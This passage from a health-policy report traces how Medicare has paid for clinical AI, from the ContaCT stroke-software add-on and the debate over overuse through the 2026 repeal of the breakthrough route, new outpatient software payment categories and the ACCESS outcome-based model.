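Mansi answered Oakden-Rayner's questions about the payment directly, and a few readers commented on the posts. One reader agreed that the real value was in additional thrombectomies, and asked how hospitals and patients would be compensated for the data that companies such as Viz.ai collected. The best-known published responses were about Medicare's decision rather than the posts. The American College of Radiology's November article makes several of the same points as Oakden-Rayner, including that hospitals receive the add-on only for patients whose care loses them money, but doesn't mention her.

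Most early reactions were favourable. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland Medical Center, told Ridley that the add-on could lead to longer-term recognition of imaging AI. He expected other stroke software companies to apply and thought the decision would draw more attention to outcomes research, but he believed Medicare would continue to move very slowly. The neurologist Ameer Hassan, who had studied the software's effect on transfer times, called the payment "a win for stroke care" in the subtitle of *New Technology Add-On Payment (NTAP) for Viz LVO* (2020).

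Erin Angel of Canon Medical Systems pointed out that ContaCT had a precedent. In 2017, CMS had agreed to pay $1,450.50 for HeartFlow's software, which analyses CT scans of patients with suspected coronary artery disease.

Michael Cannavo, an imaging consultant, shared Oakden-Rayner's view of hospitals' motives but was not troubled by it. In *Practical Considerations of AI* (2020), he argued that hospitals would use any algorithm that brought in money, and he expected Medicare to pay for AI in screening mammography soon. He did not mention Medicare's earlier payments for mammography CAD, which were the reason for Oakden-Rayner's caution.

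The American College of Radiology also welcomed the decision, but more cautiously, in a piece that AuntMinnie attributes to Gregory Nicola, chair of the College's economics commission. Nicola expected other companies to cite the decision as a precedent. But CMS had sometimes cut add-on payments steeply before they expired, and later products might be too similar to ContaCT to count as new.

Nicola developed these doubts with Melissa Chen and Lauren Parks Golding in "Who Will Pay for AI?", a March 2021 article that Ridley summarised in *Will radiologists need to buy AI themselves to drive adoption?* They thought Medicare's traditional payments were unlikely to lead to lasting adoption of AI. It was unclear how CMS would adjust DRG payments once the add-on ended, and CMS's method of setting physicians' fees could not capture the value of AI. They wrote that "the entity that receives the most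 benefit likely will pay for AI". For example, a radiology practice might buy software that helps it earn Medicare's quality bonuses, and a health system might buy software that lowers the cost of care.

The 500 hospitals fit this prediction if they bought ContaCT for the additional thrombectomies. Radiologists had no such incentive because Medicare pays the add-on to the hospital, as AuntMinnie noted in *Reimbursement for AI in radiology is more than just billable codes*.

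### Overuse and the alternatives

Parikh and Helmchen (2022) made the fullest argument about overuse, in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*. Their concern resembles Oakden-Rayner's first worry, though they don't cite the posts. AI can run automatically on huge numbers of patients at little extra cost, so paying for each use may encourage far more use than it would with an ordinary device. They expected overuse when the payment exceeds the value of the software to patients plus the time it saves clinicians. They also warned that payers would overspend unless they lowered payments as computing became cheaper.

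Parikh and Helmchen relied on evidence from older imaging and procedures because it was too early to measure the effect on AI. In November 2023, the American College of Radiology (2023) still thought it was too early to predict whether payment per use would lead to overuse. Parikh and Helmchen's argument applies better to the IDx test than to ContaCT, because they treat the add-on as payment per use, but most uses of ContaCT earn a hospital nothing.

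They proposed five alternatives, which payers could combine. One was to pay nothing extra, so that hospitals would buy AI only if it saved or earned them enough. Hospitals may judge a tool's value better than Medicare can, and they could negotiate refunds from companies whose products disappoint. But they might reject software that helps patients without improving the hospital's finances.

Another option was to pay for results, such as faster thrombectomy or less disability after a stroke. This comes closest to addressing Oakden-Rayner's concern about value, but it would be hard to do fairly. Even the Houston trial was too small to determine the effect on disability, so one hospital's yearly results would depend heavily on luck. Treatment times are easier to measure, but they don't show whether patients recovered better.

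Payers could also offer a prize for software that solves a specified problem, on condition that the winner publishes its code. Or they could pay more for AI that works across different hospitals and groups of patients. The remaining proposal was a temporary add-on payment while payers collect data, which is essentially what Medicare was already doing for ContaCT.

Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, and colleagues favoured payment per use. In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), they argued that payers should provide steady financial incentives for AI that benefits patients and none for AI that doesn't. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* (2022) compared their approach with Parikh and Helmchen's. It warned that if payers offered nothing extra, hospitals might favour AI that leads to lucrative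 services of little value to patients, and payers would lose a way to steer hospitals towards better software after regulatory approval.

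## 2021 to December 2026: which AI Medicare has paid for since

In the first post, Oakden-Rayner expected the $1,040 maximum payment to fall once CMS saw how many patients hospitals were scanning. CMS renewed the payment in August 2021 at the same maximum. By then, more than 800 US hospitals had the software, according to the company announcement in Endovascular Today's *Viz.ai's Viz LVO Stroke Triage Module Receives Renewed CMS New Technology Add-On* (2021).

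CMS probably renewed ContaCT's add-on payment more because of the pandemic than because of anything new about the software. The FDA had cleared ContaCT in early 2018, so under the usual three-year limit the add-on would most likely have ended in September 2021. But CMS set its fiscal 2022 rates from 2019 data, and those rates might not fully reflect the cost of newer products. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA 2021), CMS therefore gave one more year of add-on payments to 13 technologies whose payments were about to end. ContaCT was almost certainly among them. This kind of extension depends on a product's age, and CMS does not review the clinical evidence again before granting it, though Viz.ai presented the renewal as a ruling that its software improved outcomes.

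The payment ended on September 30, 2022. CMS went back to using recent data and stopped all 13 extended payments in its rule for fiscal 2023, *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems for Acute Care Hospitals* (2022). Many commenters asked for another year because the pandemic had kept hospitals from using new products. CMS replied that a technology no longer counts as new after two to three years on the market, however rarely hospitals use it.

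From then on, hospitals had to cover ContaCT from the ordinary DRG payment. In theory the DRG rates had risen to include it, but such increases can be small. One commenter on the 2022 rule showed that counting the cases that used its own technology, or a comparable one, raised average costs by less than 0.5%. The bonus for ContaCT had lasted two years, compared with almost sixteen for mammography CAD.

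CMS had still not decided how to price software that hospitals buy by subscription. In the 2022 rule it asked whether to recalculate the cost per patient each year from the latest subscriber numbers, the method that Oakden-Rayner thought could start a race to the bottom. Nobody commented on the question, which had come up over another AI product, Caption Guidance, used to help staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

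### How a rival shared ContaCT's payment

RapidAI sells a competing stroke program, Rapid LVO. *Understanding NTAP*, the company's guide for hospitals, says CMS decided in 2020 that the add-on could apply to technology that assists with triage and notification for large vessel occlusions, "such as Rapid LVO". But the application CMS had examined was Viz.ai's.

The likely explanation is how hospitals bill. A hospital claims an add-on by reporting a procedure code, which usually describes what a product does, not who made it. The same issue came up in the 2022 rule with two brands of disposable duodenoscope, a tube for examining the bile and pancreatic ducts. Commenters pointed out that the two brands shared a code, so hospitals could not tell CMS which one they had used.

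RapidAI's guide relies on CMS's finding that this type of software significantly improves care, and mentions no outcome evidence for Rapid LVO. If hospitals did collect the add-on for Rapid LVO, the evidence behind it was Viz.ai's data from 43 patients. That slightly weakens Oakden-Rayner's defence of the decision, because two programs that do the same job can still differ in which clots they miss, how quickly the alert arrives and how well the app fits into a stroke team's work.

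### Payment through the breakthrough route

Unlike Viz.ai, most later AI products didn't have to show substantial clinical improvement, because they took the breakthrough route. The FDA grants breakthrough designation early in development, based on a reasonable expectation, rather than proof, that a device will help people with a serious condition.

Ultromics took this route with EchoGo Heart Failure, which looks for a common type of heart failure in an ultrasound video. So did Annalise.ai, with a program that flags brain CT scans showing obstructive hydrocephalus, a dangerous build-up of fluid. The most recent example is Aidoc's software, which sorts body CT scans by urgency and covers a broad set of acute findings. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reported its add-on payment in August 2026, and the *FY2027 IPPS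 Final Rule Detailed Summary* lists the product as BriefCase-Triage and gives the maximum payment.

| | First fiscal year | Route | Maximum add-on | Implied cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | 2021 | Ordinary | $1,040 | $1,600 |
| EchoGo Heart Failure | 2024 | Breakthrough | $1,023.75 | $1,575 |
| Annalise.ai brain CT triage | 2025 | Breakthrough | $241.39 | $371 |
| Aidoc body CT triage | 2027 | Probably breakthrough | $137.53 | $212 |

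The last column is the maximum divided by 65%. The newer triage products have much lower caps than ContaCT, perhaps because CMS now assumes that a hospital will use a subscription on many more patients. Total spending could still be high, because eight payments for Aidoc's software cost Medicare more than one payment for ContaCT, and hospitals do far more body scans than scans for suspected stroke.

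None of the companies on the breakthrough route had to show CMS that patients recovered better, or even that doctors reached a diagnosis sooner. The FDA reviews such software before sale, but its review of a triage program largely covers accuracy and speed. Oakden-Rayner had defended payment for ContaCT because its maker had gone further than this. That defence doesn't apply to a product that qualified through its FDA designation, although the product may be just as useful.

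### The repeal of 2026

In April 2026 CMS proposed to close the route, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). The final rule followed on July 31. Starting with applications for fiscal 2028, every product must again show substantial clinical improvement.

By then the alternative had become the usual way in. Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* gives the figures for fiscal 2027:

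| | Breakthrough and other alternative routes | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 32 | 15 |
| Approvals | 16 | 3 |
| Expected payments in 2027 | $418 million | $481 million |

All 16 approvals in the first column were breakthrough devices, which had a success rate of 50%, compared with 20% on the ordinary route. The 50% figure understates how easy the test was, because seven of the 32 applications failed to meet the FDA requirements and others dropped out. Spending is split more evenly than approvals, because each of the three ordinary approvals will cost Medicare about six times as much as the average breakthrough device. CMS expects add-on payments, including those for 41 older products, to total about $1.74 billion in 2027, roughly double the figure for fiscal 2021.

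The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, had opposed the route since CMS first suggested it. MedPAC argued that Medicare, not the FDA, should decide what Medicare spends, and that Medicare should not pay extra for technology not yet shown to improve outcomes. Another commenter cited research on breakthrough devices that had won a similar outpatient payment between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than two-thirds of the supporting studies had met any of their main effectiveness goals, and half of those goals were surrogate measures, such as a test result that stands in for a patient's health.

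Manufacturers objected that they would have too little time to gather comparative evidence. The FDA clears many devices without a clinical trial because they are similar to older ones, so a company must gather that evidence during the same two or three years in which it can apply for the add-on. The American College of Cardiology also opposed the repeal, according to its *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Seven of the 11 heart-related products that applied through the alternative route for 2027 had won approval.

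ContaCT's history supports both sides of this argument. Viz.ai collected some evidence and won an ordinary add-on within the window, so a software startup can pass the test. But that evidence was a small before-and-after comparison. The randomised trial in Houston appeared in 2023, after the add-on had ended. A company that waited for evidence of that quality would usually be too late to apply.

CMS answered that it accepts many kinds of evidence and does not require placebo-controlled or head-to-head trials. The repeal is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a diagnostic program may still qualify without showing that it improves patients' health.

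The change will also be slow. Existing payments continue. Devices with a breakthrough designation by September 30, 2026, can use the old route for fiscal 2028 and 2029 if the FDA authorises them by May 1, 2028. Under the usual three-year limit, Medicare could pay for some of them until September 2031.

### Outpatients: a fee for each use

The add-on covers only patients admitted to a hospital. For outpatients, the hospital reports a billing code for each service, and CMS assigns each code to a payment group with a fixed rate. If CMS has too little cost data to group a service with similar ones, it can use a "new technology" group, which covers a range of costs and pays the midpoint.

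Viz.ai has also entered this market with Viz HCM, software that checks ordinary ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Medicare introduced a national payment for this kind of analysis in January 2025. Unlike with ContaCT, Viz.ai didn't have to show a substantial clinical improvement to get the payment, because CMS doesn't apply that test when it assigns a code to an outpatient payment group.

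Some of these fees are large. For 2026, CMS set a fee of $950.50 for software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries on a CT scan, according to ACC's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The amount is similar to ContaCT's $1,040, but a hospital can earn it on every covered outpatient without first losing money on the patient's care. This makes outpatient fees much closer than the ContaCT payment was to the mammography CAD payments that worried Oakden-Rayner.

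CMS does not, however, pay separately for AI that helps radiologists find lung nodules on CT. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola said a major reason for CMS's reluctance is that a separate fee might duplicate what existing codes already cover. Mammography CAD had the same problem, since Medicare was already paying radiologists to look for cancer.

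Until 2026 CMS handled such products code by code. Palmer (2026), in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*, observed that the agency is good at costing physical things, from a cotton swab to the wear on a scanner, but much less good at costing an algorithm. In July 2026 CMS proposed a separate category, "Software as a Medical Service", in its 2027 rules for outpatient departments and physicians. The category covers clinical software that analyses a patient's data and produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*.

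The outpatient proposal placed 36 billing codes in the category but did not tie their prices to what the software does for patients. CMS would move the software for the 21 codes that already had their own payment into new technology groups at about the 2026 rates. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, called this a "structured holding pen" because CMS had not yet settled on a long-term method.

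CMS issued both final rules in the first week of November 2026. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reported on December 2 that Medicare now recognises software as a medical service for payment purposes. However, officials are still asking the industry how to value particular products.

A billing code does not guarantee an AI product the rapid spread that computer-aided detection (CAD) had. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to medical AI. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Use was concentrated in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals. These figures are more than three years old, and they leave out software without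 its own code and inpatient add-on payments such as ContaCT's.

### Paying for results

The current argument is more about what Medicare should pay for than about whether it should pay for AI at all. In May 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought together people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies, and in July it published their conclusions in *Payment for Clinical AI*. The participants thought fee-for-service would make AI needlessly expensive, though this conclusion came from a discussion among experts and not a study of spending.

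Medicare bases most fees on clinicians' time and effort. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day at $100 each and AI halves the length of each visit, the doctor can see 40. At the same fee, the daily bill rises from $2,000 to $4,000 for the same amount of work. The extra visits may be worthwhile, but Medicare gets none of the saving. Software that works without a doctor could increase volume much further.

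PHTI also doubts that a fixed payment per patient is enough to get organisations to adopt AI. An organisation has to buy the software and retrain its staff before it saves anything, and the savings may go to someone else. As evidence, PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward lower spending. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, a common chronic condition, but this isn't a very good guide to the adoption of stroke software. Hospitals' early adoption of ContaCT suggests that a fixed payment can be enough, though they could expect to earn more from thrombectomies.

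PHTI's preferred payments would start high enough to encourage adoption, then fall as use grew and computing became cheaper. Oakden-Rayner had seen falling payments as a danger to developers and small hospitals, but PHTI intends them to fall because it thinks AI should lower the total cost of care. The two positions are compatible if payments fall with the developer's costs, but not if they fall only because CMS divides a subscription fee by a rising number of patients.

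Medicare's main experiment with paying for results is ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a voluntary ten-year programme that started in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations. Participants manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. According to ASHE's *CMS to launch payment model for expansion of technology-supported care access*, CMS pays them in fixed instalments, and they receive the full sum only if patients reach measurable health goals. PHTI reports that CMS makes half of the money available at the start and withholds the rest until it sees the results.

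ACCESS does not require AI, but its low rates favour companies that automate much of the work. With ContaCT, CMS examined the evidence first and then paid whether or not a particular patient recovered, whereas in ACCESS some of the proof comes later. Under a linked pilot, the FDA will let participants use certain digital devices before it has authorised them for sale, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA Unveil a Digital Health Pilot for Chronic Conditions*. Medicare can withhold part of the payment if a device fails, but that does not protect the patient who used it.

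ACCESS is also an awkward fit for most hospitals because participants cannot receive other Medicare payments for the patients they enrol. PHTI therefore expects it to attract new companies more than established providers. ACCESS also depends on outcomes that can be measured and traced to the treatment, which is much easier for blood pressure than for recovery from a stroke.

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in clinical care. According to Bettelheim, it calls for AI to be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness, and proposes outcome-based payment for managing chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. Comparing AI with present care is sensible, but after mammography CAD, CMS has good reason to do so in ordinary practice rather than in reader studies.

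The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, which PHTI had singled out as a difficult setting for outcome-based payment. A primary care patient may have diabetes, depression and a bad back, take several drugs and see several doctors. If that patient's blood pressure falls, it will be hard to tell how much the software contributed, and so how much Medicare should pay for it.
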